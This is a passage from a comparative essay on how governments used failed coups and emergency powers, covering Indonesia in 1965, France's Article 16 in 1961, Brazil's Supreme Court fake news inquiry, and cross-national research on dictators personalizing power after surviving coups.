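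The CIA study also gives Sjam a central role and describes him taking charge at the second of eight planning meetings. But its account of the conspiracy comes entirely from interrogations, and Suharto's army tortured or threatened at least some of its prisoners. Supardjo's analysis is more reliable in this respect, because he wrote it for his fellow conspirators before his arrest. He joined the plot late, though, and could not have seen all of the planning. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Professional blindness and missing the mark* also criticises Roosa for leaving out trial evidence that Supardjo had played a double role before the action. If he had, there would be more reason to question his analysis, which is the document Roosa relies on most.

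### Why a real plot could still be a pretext

The murders were real, and the army had reasons to fear the PKI. The party had a secret network among officers and had called for the government to arm huge numbers of civilians as a "fifth force" beside the military. Roosa also writes that it wanted a one-party state and intimidated its rivals. Any government would have had grounds to arrest the plotters and investigate the party's leaders.

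But the army had been considering a takeover before the plot. A group of generals around Yani met in 1965 to discuss the political situation. One of them, General Parman, reportedly said that the army was preparing to take power once Sukarno was gone, and that some officers wanted to act earlier if the PKI obtained an armed militia. Because Sukarno was popular, the generals needed a way to move against the party while appearing to defend him. The American ambassador, Howard Jones, said in March 1965 that a failed PKI coup might be the most effective way to reverse Indonesia's political direction. This evidence shows that influential people had already seen how useful a failed coup would be. It does not prove that the army or the United States arranged the plot, and nobody has substantiated the claim that the CIA was involved.

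Melvin also found that the army had made practical preparations, holding exercises in Sumatra from March 1965 and setting up a new command structure in Aceh in August, which it activated on 1 October. An army might make such preparations simply to defend itself against a powerful rival, and Melvin does not believe that officers necessarily foresaw how many people they would kill. Her evidence that the army intended early on to destroy the PKI is therefore stronger than the evidence that it planned to kill on that scale.

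The reach of the campaign is harder to explain as self-defence. The army kept arresting and killing people for months after the last rebels had given up. A government handbook from 1968 claimed that every PKI member was involved in the plot, directly or indirectly, because members had a duty to report crimes and the leaders' decisions bound them all. Roosa points out that three million people could hardly have known a secret that had escaped army intelligence. Sukarno had dealt with earlier rebellions more narrowly. He banned two parties whose leaders had supported a regional revolt in the late 1950s, but did not imprison or kill people merely for belonging to them. He also pardoned the Islamist rebels of Darul Islam, except their top leaders.

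The government also made its version of events difficult to test. Suharto had an officer execute Aidit, the party chairman, in November 1965, before he could testify in court. The special military tribunal that tried other suspects acquitted no one. The government executed four of the movement's five main leaders by firing squad and kept the fifth, Latief, in isolation for years before his trial in 1978. A government trying to find out how far the conspiracy reached would have wanted to keep these witnesses alive.

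### The security command until 1988

Suharto headed Kopkamtib until November 1969, then passed it to other generals. It continued to suppress dissent long after the PKI no longer existed. Benny Moerdani, its commander from 1983 to 1988, also commanded the armed forces for most of that time, so one officer controlled both the regular military and the body that policed civilian politics.

Officials justified these powers by warning of the "latent danger of communism" and of hidden agents in "formless organisations". This threat was almost impossible to disprove, since the absence of visible communists could be taken as a sign that they were hiding. Officials had to swear that neither they nor their families had links to the PKI. After 1984, television stations had to broadcast a four-hour film about the generals' murders on the eve of each anniversary.

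The government abolished Kopkamtib on 5 September 1988, almost 23 years after the movement collapsed, and replaced it with another agency, Bakorstanas. Roosa regards this as little more than a change of name. The ban on the PKI outlasted Suharto's rule. Budiardjo reported in 2007, nine years after Suharto resigned, that the attorney general's staff had burned thousands of copies of a school history book because it did not link the party to the 30 September Movement.

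## France after 1961 and Brazil after 2023

The security command that Suharto set up in Indonesia lasted almost 23 years. France and Brazil also answered real attacks on their governments with exceptional powers, but both kept holding elections that incumbents could lose. In France, President Charles de Gaulle kept emergency powers for about five months after a coup attempt collapsed in April 1961. In Brazil, the Supreme Court held the exceptional powers. It opened a criminal inquiry into threats against its own justices in 2019, extended it to allies of President Jair Bolsonaro, and closed it only in November 2026.

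### The Algiers putsch and Article 16

On the night of 21 April 1961, French paratroopers seized Algiers on behalf of four retired generals: Maurice Challe, Edmond Jouhaud, Raoul Salan and André Zeller. The generals wanted to stop President de Gaulle from giving up French Algeria. In a referendum that January, three-quarters of voters had approved self-determination for the territory. On 23 April de Gaulle spoke on television and radio and forbade soldiers to obey the rebels. Many conscripts in Algeria heard him on transistor radios and refused to cooperate with the putsch, which had collapsed by 26 April.

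On the day of his speech, de Gaulle also invoked Article 16 of the constitution. It lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances require if the country's institutions, independence, territory or treaty commitments are under serious and immediate threat and the constitutional authorities can no longer function normally. The president must consult the prime minister, the heads of both houses of parliament and the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, but none of them can stop him. Parliament meets automatically, and he may not dissolve the National Assembly.

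The second condition was open to doubt, since the government and parliament in Paris were still working. The Constitutional Council advised that it was met because the rebels had taken over state powers in Algeria and imprisoned senior officials, including a government minister. That reasoning no longer applied once the rebels surrendered.

De Gaulle used Article 16 to widen internment without trial, ban publications that supported the rebellion, set up two special military courts and let the police hold suspects for up to 15 days. The government disbanded three parachute regiments, removed about 220 officers from their commands and put more than 100 on trial. On 31 May 1961 one of the new courts sentenced Challe and Zeller to 15 years in prison. The purge was severe for the units involved, but it was much more narrowly aimed at the plotters than Turkey's dismissal of more than 100,000 public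 employees after 2016.

De Gaulle kept Article 16 in force until 29 September. He had some reason to expect more violence, because settlers and soldiers in the Secret Army Organisation (OAS) were carrying out bombings and assassinations, and tried to kill him on 8 September. The OAS's violence could meet the first condition of Article 16, but not the second, because it had not stopped the constitutional authorities from functioning.

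Deputies had little power to object. When the opposition tabled a motion of censure that September, the Constitutional Council declined to say whether deputies could vote on it. The Assembly's president, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, a supporter of de Gaulle, then ruled the motion inadmissible.

A separate state of emergency, under a 1955 law, remained in force after de Gaulle gave up Article 16. On 17 October 1961 the Paris police attacked Algerians who were demonstrating against a curfew aimed only at them. Historians' estimates of the death toll range from several dozen to more than 200. In February 1962 nine people died after the police charged a banned demonstration against the OAS. The emergency did not authorise this violence, but restrictions introduced after a putsch by defenders of French Algeria now affected Algerians and opponents of the OAS.

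### What French judges could review

De Gaulle set up special courts under two different legal powers, and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, treated them very differently.

The first case concerned the Special Military Tribunal, which de Gaulle had created under Article 16 on 3 May 1961. A group of officers asked the Conseil d'État to annul the decision creating it. In *Rubin de Servens*, decided on 2 March 1962, the judges held that invoking Article 16 was an "act of government", according to the text of the ruling in Panthéon-Sorbonne's *La justiciabilité des actes de l'Administration*. They therefore could not review whether de Gaulle had been right to invoke it or how long he kept it in force.

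The judges then divided the measures taken under Article 16 into two groups. People could challenge a measure in court if it concerned something the executive could normally regulate by itself. If it concerned something that normally required an act of parliament, it had the rank of legislation and the Conseil d'État could not review it. Creating criminal courts is a matter for parliament, so the challenge to the tribunal failed. Judges could therefore review the president's minor measures but not those that intruded most on parliament's powers.

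The second case began on 8 April 1962, when voters in a referendum approved the agreement that ended the war in Algeria, along with a law that let the president carry it out by ordinance. The following month the High Military Tribunal, the other court created under Article 16, spared Salan's life. De Gaulle replaced it on 1 June with a Military Court of Justice whose verdicts nobody could appeal. Since Article 16 was no longer in force, he based the new court on the referendum law. The court sentenced André Canal, a member of the OAS, to death in September.

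Canal challenged the ordinance that had created the court, and won on 19 October 1962. The Conseil d'État reasoned that the referendum law had only let the president use his regulatory power, exceptionally and within limits, on matters that normally belong to parliament. It had not let him exercise legislative power himself, so the ordinance was an administrative act, which judges could review. They annulled it because it departed seriously from the general principles of criminal law, especially by banning appeals, and carrying out the agreement on Algeria did not require such serious departures.

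De Gaulle could probably have protected the Military Court of Justice from review if Article 16 had still been in force, because *Rubin de Servens* covered this kind of measure. Giving up the power in September 1961 therefore had a real effect a year later, even though he did it voluntarily.

The ruling helped Canal, whose sentence de Gaulle commuted, but parliament soon undid much of the ruling's effect. In January 1963 it gave the president's ordinances the force of law and created a permanent State Security Court, in which military officers could sit beside civilian judges. Another law let the Military Court of Justice finish its pending cases. That court sentenced Jean-Marie Bastien-Thiry to death for leading an attempt to kill de Gaulle in August 1962, and a firing squad executed him in March 1963.

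The State Security Court operated until 1981, nineteen years after Algeria became independent, and also tried spies and Breton and Corsican separatists. Parliament abolished it after François Mitterrand, a long-standing critic of de Gaulle's special courts, won the presidency. The court, a permanent body created by an ordinary act of parliament, lasted far longer than the use of emergency powers under Article 16.

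De Gaulle also strengthened the presidency. In October 1962, two months after the attempt on his life, he called a referendum on electing the president by popular vote. He bypassed the usual amendment procedure, which requires both houses of parliament to approve a change first. Deputies brought down his government in protest, but 62 percent of voters voted yes. The reform gave later presidents more authority without making them hard to remove. De Gaulle needed a second round to win re-election in 1965, and he resigned in 1969 after losing another referendum.

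In 2008 parliament amended Article 16. After 30 days, the head of either house, 60 deputies or 60 senators can ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions still hold. After 60 days the council must examine the question even if nobody asks, and it may do so again at any time. Under these rules, deputies could have requested a review in late May 1961, and the council would have had to conduct one in late June, three months before de Gaulle gave up his powers. The council's opinion is public, but the article does not require the president to follow it. No president has invoked Article 16 since 1961, so nobody knows whether a president would follow the council's opinion.

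### Brazil's Supreme Court investigates threats against itself

In Brazil, the police normally investigate crimes and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. On 14 March 2019 the president of the Supreme Court, Dias Toffoli, opened a criminal inquiry without a request from either. It covered false news, threats and defamation against the court, its justices and their families, and Brazilians came to call it the fake news inquiry. Toffoli relied on Article 43 of the internal rules, which concerns crimes committed on the court's premises. He also chose Justice Alexandre de Moraes to run the inquiry, although the court normally assigns cases by lottery.

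Some of the threats were grave. One social media post called for people to rape and kill the justices' daughters. But the STF's *Inquérito 4.781 Distrito Federal* (2026), the order closing the inquiry, also records that Moraes had a magazine article about a member of the court taken down in April 2019. The article was about Toffoli and appeared in *Crusoé*. Moraes withdrew the takedown order within a week. He also authorised searches over posts that he considered gravely offensive to the court.

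The day after Toffoli opened the inquiry, the prosecutor-general, Raquel Dodge, asked which facts it covered and why the court had the power to investigate them. She later asked for it to be closed. Moraes rejected her request by himself on 16 April.

The political party Rede Sustentabilidade then challenged the inquiry. It argued that nobody had identified suspects or any crime on the court's premises, and that judges should not conduct criminal investigations, according to Correio Braziliense's *Após sete anos, inquérito das fake news deixa legado de debates* (2026). In June 2020 the justices upheld the inquiry by ten votes to one. Justice Edson Fachin, who wrote the leading opinion, held that the court could open an investigation when prosecutors and the federal police failed to act. He wanted to exclude journalism from the inquiry, as well as individual comments unconnected to organised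 and paid disinformation, but moved closer to Moraes's position during the hearing.

As the inquiry grew, Moraes froze bank accounts, cancelled passports and blocked social media profiles. In 2021 he used its evidence to open a second inquiry into "digital militias", an alleged criminal organisation that produced and financed disinformation against public institutions. By April 2026 he had listed 13 inquiries connected to the first, according to Jovem Pan's *Pedido de arquivamento do inquérito das fake news não anula condenações; entenda*. One concerned Bolsonaro's disclosure of confidential police material about an alleged hack of the electoral court.

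### The attack of 8 January and the coup trial

Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Some of his supporters camped outside army bases and called on the armed forces to intervene. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of them stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Most were civilians, and no army units joined them, so the attack itself does not fit Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup.

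Lula decreed federal control of the capital's police until 31 January. Congress approved the decree, which ended on time. Moraes suspended the capital's governor for 90 days, although nobody had asked him to, and ordered the police to clear the camps. The full court later confirmed the suspension, and Moraes let the governor return in March.

The police also investigated what Bolsonaro had done while president. In February 2025 the prosecutor-general, Paulo Gonet, charged him and a group of ministers, officers and aides with plotting to keep him in power, which would have been a self-coup. The former commanders of the army and air force testified that Bolsonaro had talked to them about measures to overturn the election and that they had refused to take part. A general admitted writing what investigators described as a plan to kill Lula, his running mate and Moraes, but said it contained only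 his private thoughts. Bolsonaro denied planning a coup and said he had considered only constitutional options.

On 11 September 2025 a panel of five justices voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. Luiz Fux, the dissenting justice, voted to acquit him and argued that the court had no jurisdiction over a former president. By October 2026 Bolsonaro was serving his sentence under house arrest, according to KJZZ's *Brazil's left-wing President Lula elected for fourth term* (2026).

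### Orders against accounts and platforms

Moraes issued many of his orders to block social media accounts under seal. The platforms had to obey them, but the account holders often could not read the reasons and so found the orders hard to contest.

The best-known dispute began in August 2024, when the platform X refused to block several accounts and closed its office in Brazil. Brazilian law requires foreign companies to have a legal representative in the country. Moraes gave X a deadline to name one, then suspended the whole platform on 30 August. He also threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who used a virtual private network to reach it. The five-justice panel that later tried Bolsonaro unanimously upheld the suspension. X blocked the accounts, paid its fines, appointed a representative and returned on 8 October.

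A court needs some way to enforce its orders against a foreign company with no local staff, and the suspension ended once X complied. But for more than five weeks the suspension cut off millions of users who had broken no law, and the fines for using a VPN applied to people who had no part in the dispute.

### Protector or interested party?

Defenders of the court argue that nobody else would have acted. In September 2019 Bolsonaro chose Augusto Aras as prosecutor-general from outside the shortlist that prosecutors elect, and critics accused Aras of shielding the president for the next four years. Federal prosecutors decide whether to charge a president, so an inactive prosecutor-general could have left Bolsonaro almost free from criminal investigation. When Fachin closed the inquiry in 2026, he wrote that it had been important in protecting the court and the constitutional order. Exame's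 *STF arquiva Inquérito das Fake News após mais de sete anos* (2026) reports that he credited the investigations with more than 1,600 criminal cases and hundreds of convictions.

The argument is less clear-cut for March 2019 than for the years under Aras, because Bolsonaro had not appointed Dodge, who ran the prosecutor-general's office when Toffoli opened the inquiry. In 2020 Fachin did accuse that office and the federal police of failing to investigate attacks on the court, according to Gazeta's *Fachin arquiva inquérito das fake news no STF*. The figure of 1,600 cases is a poor measure of the original inquiry, since it is close to the number the court opened over the January attack alone. A Gazeta reports only eight sets of charges directly linked to the inquiry's first purpose, against 220 closed cases and 11 that went to lower courts. So few charges make it harder to justify seven years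 of searches and account blocks by their results in court, although the threats were no less real and the investigation may have deterred others.

Critics object most to the number of roles Moraes held. He directed the investigation into threats against his own court. He also headed the electoral court from August 2022 to June 2024. *Folha de S.Paulo* reported in 2024 that he had informally asked the electoral court's staff for information about targets of his inquiry, according to Ecos da Noticia's *Cresce pressão interna no STF para encerramento do inquérito das fake news* (2024). Moraes replied that he had followed normal procedure, and several justices publicly defended him. The Brazilian bar association complained in 2020 and 2022 that defence lawyers could not get full access to the files. Moraes maintained that they had the access they were entitled to.

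Moraes then led the case on a plot that, according to the prosecution, included killing him and others. In December 2024 the justices refused by nine votes to one to disqualify him, reasoning that the victim of the alleged crimes was the public as a whole. A practical argument for that decision is that a defendant could otherwise get rid of a judge by threatening him. But Moraes was the only one of the court's eleven justices named in the alleged plan, so another justice could have led the case without giving defendants a way to disqualify the whole court.

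The trial had protections that the 2019 inquiry lacked. A prosecutor brought the charges, five justices voted, and the hearings were televised live. The two commanders' testimony also did not depend on Moraes's role. The objection is therefore stronger against the inquiry, and against his place on the panel, than against the evidence that Bolsonaro tried to stay in power.

### How the inquiry closed

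In early September 2026, days after Justice André Mendonça unsealed a police report containing messages to Moraes from a banker, Moraes added accusations of abuse of authority and political favouritism against Mendonça to the fake news inquiry, according to Crítica's *Fachin decide tirar Moraes da relatoria do inquérito das fake news* (2026). The banker, Daniel Vorcaro, was in custody over an alleged multibillion fraud at Banco Master. Jornal do Brasil's *Fachin repreende Dino e Mendonça e assume inquérito das fake news* (2026) reports that the bank had a contract worth 131 million reais with the law firm of Moraes's wife. The federal police later saw no grounds to investigate Moraes over the messages, according to Estado de Minas' *Fachin determina arquivamento do Inquérito das Fake News após 7 anos* (2026). Whatever the merits of the accusations against Mendonça, Moraes had used an inquiry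 he controlled against a fellow member of the court who had just released material about him.

Fachin, by then president of the court, took the inquiry away from Moraes on 9 September and removed the accusations against Mendonça from it. He closed the inquiry on 9 November at Gonet's request. According to Correio's *Fachin arquiva inquérito das fake news no STF* (2026), Fachin held that the 2020 ruling had not authorised an open-ended investigation, and that an insult to a justice's honour was not enough to justify one. These limits were close to those he had first proposed in 2020.

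Closing the main inquiry did not annul any evidence, order or conviction. Some 104 related proceedings still needed individual review, and frozen bank accounts stayed frozen until a judge reconsidered each one (Último Segundo, *Fim do inquérito das fake news não encerra investigações no STF*, 2026). On 16 November Moraes was still overseeing the digital militias inquiry and another into whether Bolsonaro had interfered with the federal police (Jornal de Brasília, *Moraes mantém investigações contra Jair Bolsonaro mesmo após arquivamento do inquérito*, 2026).

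Two of the smaller cases show the harm the delays did. On 3 December Fachin closed an investigation of Bolsonaro's statements about covid-19. The Rio Times' *Brazil Court Closes Bolsonaro Covid Inquiry* (2026) reports that prosecutors had first asked for this in February 2023 because they saw no sign of a crime, so Bolsonaro remained under investigation for almost four more years. Prosecutors believed they had evidence that Carla Zambelli, a former member of Congress, had incited the armed forces against the constitutional authorities. Moraes had to close that case on 18 November because the three-year time limit had passed, according to Correio's *Moraes arquiva investigação contra Carla Zambelli por defender intervenção militar* (2026).

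### The October 2026 election

Jair Bolsonaro could not run for president in 2026. The electoral court had already barred him from office until 2030 for attacking the voting system in front of foreign ambassadors. His son Flávio, a senator, ran instead, promising to pardon his father and seek Moraes's impeachment. He won the first round on 4 October with 47.0 percent to Lula's 45.2. Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.8 percent, a lead of about 4.4 million votes, according to El Comercio's *¿Quién ganó las elecciones en Brasil 2026?* (2026). A candidate who openly opposed the court came close to winning the presidency, which is evidence that the justices had not shut the opposition out of politics.

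The runoff also drew the court into a new dispute. Lula's campaign complained that some cities had taken buses out of service, and Justice Cristiano Zanin, formerly Lula's personal lawyer, extended voting by two hours after some polling stations had already closed. Flávio Bolsonaro had asked for more time in areas with heavy rain, but called the decision a "dirty trick" and said he would seek to annul the election, according to The Standard's *Brazil's Lula clinches poll victory, Bolsonaro seeks to annul election* (2026). His complaint does not show that the extension changed the result.

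### Who could overrule the protector

| Power | Who used it | Who could overrule it | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 16 | De Gaulle | No one while it was in force | September 1961, by his own decision |
| Military Court of Justice | Judges appointed by de Gaulle | The Conseil d'État, until parliament intervened | 1963 |
| State Security Court | Judges and military officers | Parliament, by abolishing it | 1981 |
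| Federal control of the capital's police | Lula | Congress | 31 January 2023, as planned |
| Fake news inquiry | Moraes, then Fachin | The other justices | November 2026 |
| Digital militias inquiry | Moraes | The other justices | Still open in mid-November 2026 |

De Gaulle faced weaker legal limits in 1961 than Moraes did in 2019, because nobody could end Article 16 against his will. But voters could remove de Gaulle, whereas Brazilian justices do not face elections and may serve until 75. The Senate can remove them by a two-thirds vote, but it has never done so.

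The other justices could have stopped Moraes at any time, and they confirmed many of his decisions. Those votes are some evidence that he was acting within the law, but weaker evidence than a ruling by outsiders would have been, because the inquiry protected the justices who were voting. Four court presidents left him in charge of the inquiry, and their successor, Fachin, removed him only after Moraes had used it against another justice.

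## What comparative studies show about failed coups and emergency rule

Governments in Turkey, Iraq, Indonesia, France and Brazil responded to coup threats in very different ways, and five countries are too few to show which response is typical. Historians also tend to write about such countries because so much changed there. Cross-national studies try to include every failed coup on record, even those that changed little, and compare what happened to leaders who survived one and leaders who did not face one. Most of this research covers dictatorships, where nearly three-quarters of coup attempts happen. About half of all attempts since 1946 have failed.

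### Measuring a dictator's personal power

*The Rush To Personalize* (Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, 2023) is the most direct test of whether rulers who survive a coup go on to personalize power at the expense of the people who govern with them. It covers dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010.

They used a yearly score that other researchers had built from eight questions about each regime. Four concern the security forces: whether the dictator personally controls them, has created a paramilitary force loyal only to him, promotes officers for loyalty, and has had officers arrested or killed without trial. The other four concern civilian politics: whether he alone makes high appointments, whether he has founded his own party, whether he chooses its executive committee, and whether that committee is absent or simply approves his decisions. Personal power can't be observed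 directly, so a statistical model treats the answers as imperfect signs of it and combines them into a score from 0 to 1.

Iraq's score, for example, rose from 0.521 to 0.782 after the security chief's failed coup in 1973. Vladimir Putin's score rose from 0.541 to 0.606 over the whole of the 2000s, when he faced no coup attempt.

On average, a dictator's score rose by 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 in a year when he survived one. Timoneda and colleagues also compared each leader's scores in the three years before and after a failed coup, allowing for changes in oil income, military spending and the economy. The predicted score fell from 0.385 to about 0.36 before the coup. It then rose from 0.366 to 0.497 within two years, an increase of about 36 percent, and levelled off in the third year.

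Researchers disagree about which events count as coup attempts, so the team ran each test on two partly overlapping lists, one of 139 failed coups and the other of 176. The score rose soon after a failed coup on both lists.

### The synthetic control test

A leader's score might have risen even without a coup. To estimate by how much, Timoneda and colleagues used synthetic control, a method that combines several real leaders into an artificial one for comparison. For example, if a dictator has a score of 0.30 before a failed coup, a leader with a score of 0.20 and another with 0.45, weighted at 60 and 40 percent, also average 0.30. A computer searches for the weights that make the combined score follow the dictator's as closely as possible in the years before the coup. Any gap between the two scores afterwards is the estimated effect of the failed coup.

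The team applied the method to 23 leaders who had survived a failed coup and faced no successful coup within three years of it. They drew the comparison group from 39 leaders who had faced a successful coup but no failed one. They reasoned that luck helps decide whether a coup succeeds, so both groups had probably faced a similar risk. The two groups' scores followed similar paths before the failed coup, then diverged by 0.06 within twelve months, more than six times the average yearly rise.

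Two of these choices may make the effect look larger than it was. The 23 exclude leaders who survived one coup but fell to another within three years, and those leaders may have gained the least power from surviving the first. The comparison leaders were all overthrown in coups, so they may have been weaker in ways the score does not capture, such as having fewer loyal troops near the palace. Matching the scores beforehand reduces this second problem but can't remove it.

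### Which powers grew, and for how long

Dictators often purge officers after a failed coup, and the score counts purges, so purges alone could have produced the whole result. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* therefore repeats the main test for each of the eight parts of the score. Three parts rose clearly whichever list of coups was used: promotion for loyalty, purges, and the dictator's control over high appointments. The evidence that dictators created new paramilitary forces was weak and appeared with only one list.

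Promotion for loyalty had the largest estimates, 0.16 and 0.24, compared with 0.08 and 0.16 for purges, but the sizes are not directly comparable because the loyalty question has three possible answers and the purge question has two. More convincingly, the score for the security forces still rose when the researchers left purges out. The score for party control rose less, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

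Control over appointments outlasts a purge because it lets a ruler choose his rivals' successors for years. Benin is one of the clearest examples. In January 1975 a captain in the ruling junta led part of a commando unit in a failed attack on the junta's leader, Mathieu Kérékou. In June soldiers shot Kérékou's popular interior minister, supposedly over an affair with Kérékou's wife. Kérékou then purged older officers from the rival southern group, promoted northerners and built up a presidential guard trained by North Koreans. He also founded the country's only legal party. His score nearly tripled within the year, from 0.23 to 0.65.

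The evidence that the effect lasts is weaker. In yearly data covering leaders' whole time in office, the eight estimates of the increase ranged from about 0.05 to 0.06 after allowing for other factors. Six could not be distinguished from zero by the usual standards, and the other two met only the loosest of those standards. Dictators' scores also tend to rise the longer they stay in office. A failed coup may therefore often speed up a concentration of power that would have happened more slowly without it.

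### Coups compared with other threats

Timoneda and colleagues found that rulers' scores did not rise after an assassination attempt or the start of a civil war, although they should have if rulers could use any threat as a pretext. The average score fell sharply after a failed assassination attempt and then recovered slowly. It dipped slightly when a civil war began and then returned to its earlier level.

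Their explanation is that a failed coup forces officers to take sides, which shows the ruler who is disloyal. Those who stayed loyal realise that another faction might have thrown them out, or worse, so they become more willing to accept measures that protect him. An assassin may act alone and reveal little about anyone else. A civil war makes the ruler depend more on his army, so antagonising it then is risky.

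Events in Sierra Leone in March 1971 fit this account. The army commander, John Bangura, took over an attempt to overthrow the prime minister, Siaka Stevens, and other senior officers arrested Bangura. Stevens brought in at least 200 soldiers from neighbouring Guinea within days and proposed a new paramilitary force eleven days after the attempt. Within a month, he pushed through a constitution that politicians had been debating for years, with an addition that made him executive president. The new army chief did not object to the paramilitary force, partly because he knew the other senior officers supported Stevens.

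The comparison does not rule out pretexts, however, because a failed coup may be a better pretext than an assassination attempt. It casts suspicion on officers and ministers whom the ruler already wanted to remove. After the 1926 attempt on Atatürk's life, for instance, coup accusations were made against opposition officers as well as the would-be assassins.

### Why coups do not fail at random

Coups don't fail at random. A ruler with loyal guards and divided opponents is more likely to survive a coup, and he would also find it easier to concentrate power if no coup took place. Medical trials avoid this problem by assigning the treatment at random, so the two groups should differ only by chance.

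Algeria in 1967 shows how hard it is to separate the two. Houari Boumédiène had been bypassing the ruling council since June because a rival faction outnumbered him there. On 10 December he dismissed or reassigned five council members. Four days later Tahar Zbiri, the army commander and leader of the rival faction, sent tanks towards the capital, but loyal police and air force units stopped them. Boumédiène then dissolved the army's general staff and took command himself. His score rose from 0.427 to 0.59, but he had started pushing his rivals aside before the coup attempt, which partly provoked it. The loyalty of the units that saved him would also have helped him even without the coup attempt.

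Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, argues that a dictator should purge when his rivals are temporarily too weak to remove him, rather than when the risk of a coup is highest, because the targets of a purge may strike first. Koga tested this on military purges by 438 dictators in 110 countries from 1969 to 2003 and found strong support. If the argument is right, weak rivals may explain both why a coup fails and why a purge follows. But Koga also argues that a failed coup makes it harder for the remaining rivals to organise, so the coup itself may cause some of the later purges.

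Timoneda and colleagues have two good answers to the problem. They compare each leader with himself over time, which removes the effect of any advantage he had throughout his rule, such as belonging to a large ethnic group. They also checked whether scores rose in the one, two or three years before a failed coup, which would suggest that leaders were already concentrating power, and found no clear sign of it. But the scores are yearly, so they cannot show a change in the last weeks before a coup, like Boumédiène's dismissals. The study is strong evidence that dictators usually gain personal power soon after surviving a coup. It is less certain how much of that gain results from the coup, and the published estimates may be somewhat too high.

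### Can a failed coup lead to liberalization?

Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell, who compiled one of the two lists of coups, reached the more hopeful conclusion in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?* (2016) that failed coups, as well as successful ones, could make democratization more likely. A leader who has nearly lost power knows that people close to him are unhappy enough to risk their lives. He may offer reforms to remove their grievances, and can hope for a stronger economy and better foreign relations in return.

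Timoneda and colleagues object that sharing power also helps a ruler's rivals organise. He would give them a better chance to remove him in return for a promise of loyalty they could break.

Powell later doubted the finding on failed coups. He, Mwita Chacha and Gary Smith re-examined African cases one by one and concluded that some of the apparent successes were probably false positives. A country might hold elections after a failed coup, for instance, because reforms were already under way. They suggested that failed coups tend to reinforce a country's existing direction, so a liberalizing government may continue to open up while a repressive one becomes harsher. John Chin, who co-wrote *The Rush To Personalize*, repeated Thyne and Powell's statistical analysis in 2017 and found that some kinds of successful coup were followed by democratization, but found no such effect for failed ones.

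The two lines of research also measure different things. A move to democracy is rare and changes the whole system of government, while a personalization score can rise or fall within the same dictatorship. This difference slightly biases *The Rush To Personalize*, because a country that becomes democratic after a failed coup drops out of its data on dictatorships. Such cases are too few to explain the average increase in personalization, but the study provides little evidence about leaders who responded to a failed coup by giving up power.

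The study doesn't cover democracies, so its results can't be applied directly to France in 1961 or Brazil in 2023, where the people with exceptional powers still faced elections or independent institutions. Indonesia raises a different difficulty, because the officer who put down the plot gained power at the president's expense.

### Purges, repression and rival forces

Malcolm Easton and Randolph Siverson compared leaders across countries in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état* (2018). They found that leaders who survive a failed coup often turn to purges, and they linked purges to a longer stay in office. Cause and effect are again hard to separate, because a ruler strong enough to carry out a large purge would probably have lasted longer anyway.

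In *The Morning After* (2022), Laure Bokobza and colleagues tracked individual cabinet members in autocracies and found that ministers were more likely to lose their jobs after a failed coup, especially if they held a high rank or a strategic post. High-ranking ministers may have been more deeply involved in the plots, but rulers also have the most reason to fear them, whether or not they were involved. The pattern is therefore consistent with both honest investigations and leaders using a failed coup to remove rivals.

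Failed coups affect ordinary people too. In *Deterring Threats and Settling Scores* (2020), Travis Curtice and Daniel Arnon studied physical integrity rights, which protect people from killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment, and found more repression after failed coups. Timoneda and colleagues suggest that personalization may be part of the reason, since other research has found that dictators use more violence as they concentrate power.

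Some rulers respond by building up rival armed forces. Erica De Bruin collected data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years for *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). She found that coups are less likely to succeed where rulers have built up such forces. But regular soldiers may resent a new force that is better paid or equipped, and attempt a coup because of it.

Counterbalancing can also make a coup bloodier. In a country with a single army, soldiers who think the plotters are winning have good reason to join them and avoid a fight. Members of a presidential guard often do not have that choice, because the new rulers would probably disband the guard or put its officers on trial. So they may keep fighting even when the coup is going well, and De Bruin finds that this can turn a coup attempt into a civil war.

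### Niger and Nigeria

Niger's military ruler, Abdourahamane Tiani, commanded the presidential guard for twelve years before he seized power in July 2023. On the night of 28 August 2026, soldiers attacked several sites in the capital, Niamey. Loyal troops defeated them with the help of Russian mercenaries, according to Vanguard's *Niger appoints new chief of staff after thwarted mutiny* (2026). On 11 September Tiani replaced the head of the armed forces without giving a reason.

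Bénin Web TV's *Niger* (2026) cites a security source as saying that dozens and perhaps hundreds of soldiers were under arrest, though the government gave no figure. An officer close to Tiani was leading the inquiry. The authorities also arrested two former ministers, and the journalist Moussa Kaka disappeared on 31 August. According to Deutsche Welle's *Niger* (2026), officials had not said whether the civilians' arrests were connected to the mutiny.

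The rapid changes in the army fit the cross-national pattern. Tiani's wider powers are harder to attribute to the mutiny, because he had already dissolved the political parties and obtained a renewable five-year term. In September he stripped five people, including a former prime minister, of their nationality, but RFI's *Niger* reports that he had been doing this to critics and to allies of the old government for two years.

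Niger also illustrates the resentment De Bruin describes. The presidential guard gets the best equipment and the safest postings, while other units suffer heavy losses against jihadist groups. Most of the mutineers came from a special forces battalion in one of the most dangerous regions. allAfrica's *Mali*, an analysis of the region's military governments, points out that a ruler can dismiss individual plotters but not an entire battalion that is holding the front line.

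In neighbouring Nigeria the dispute is over whether officers planned a coup. Security forces arrested a group of officers in late September 2025, and President Bola Tinubu cancelled the Independence Day parade. The military first attributed the arrests to indiscipline and denied reports of a plot. In January 2026 it admitted that it suspected officers of planning to overthrow the government. Tinubu had by then replaced the heads of the armed forces, the navy and the air force. According to Premium Times' *Nigeria* (2026), many Nigerians had dismissed the plot as a ruse.

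The denials are some evidence that the government did not invent the plot to justify repression, since it would then normally have wanted to publicise it. Premium Times also based a series of articles on about 7,400 pages of investigation files, which include the alleged leader's notes, bank records and messages. But the files also contain suspects' statements, which defendants say investigators forced them to make. Officers told a court martial that intelligence officials had made them copy pre-written confessions (Omonobi, 2026, *Military postpones ruling in alleged coup plot trial against Tinubu*). The military postponed the court's ruling on those statements four times, most recently to 5 October.

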